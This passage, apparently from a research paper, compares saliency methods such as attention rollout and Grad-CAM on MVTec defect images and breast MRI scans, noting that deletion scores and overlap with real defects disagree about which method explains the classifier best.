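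On MVTec, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four networks' standard maps but the best overlap with the actual defects, .244 against .141 or less for the others. Even if zeros were a bad fill for those photographs, making the deletion score unreliable, overlap with the defects does not measure what the classifier used.

In the malignant breast MRI case pictured, every class-specific method highlights the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores over the whole test set ranged from .336 to .447. In a scan without a lesion, the maps from Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout looked noticeably different, although the two methods had the same deletion score. A radiologist who saw only one of these scans would have no basis for choosing a method.
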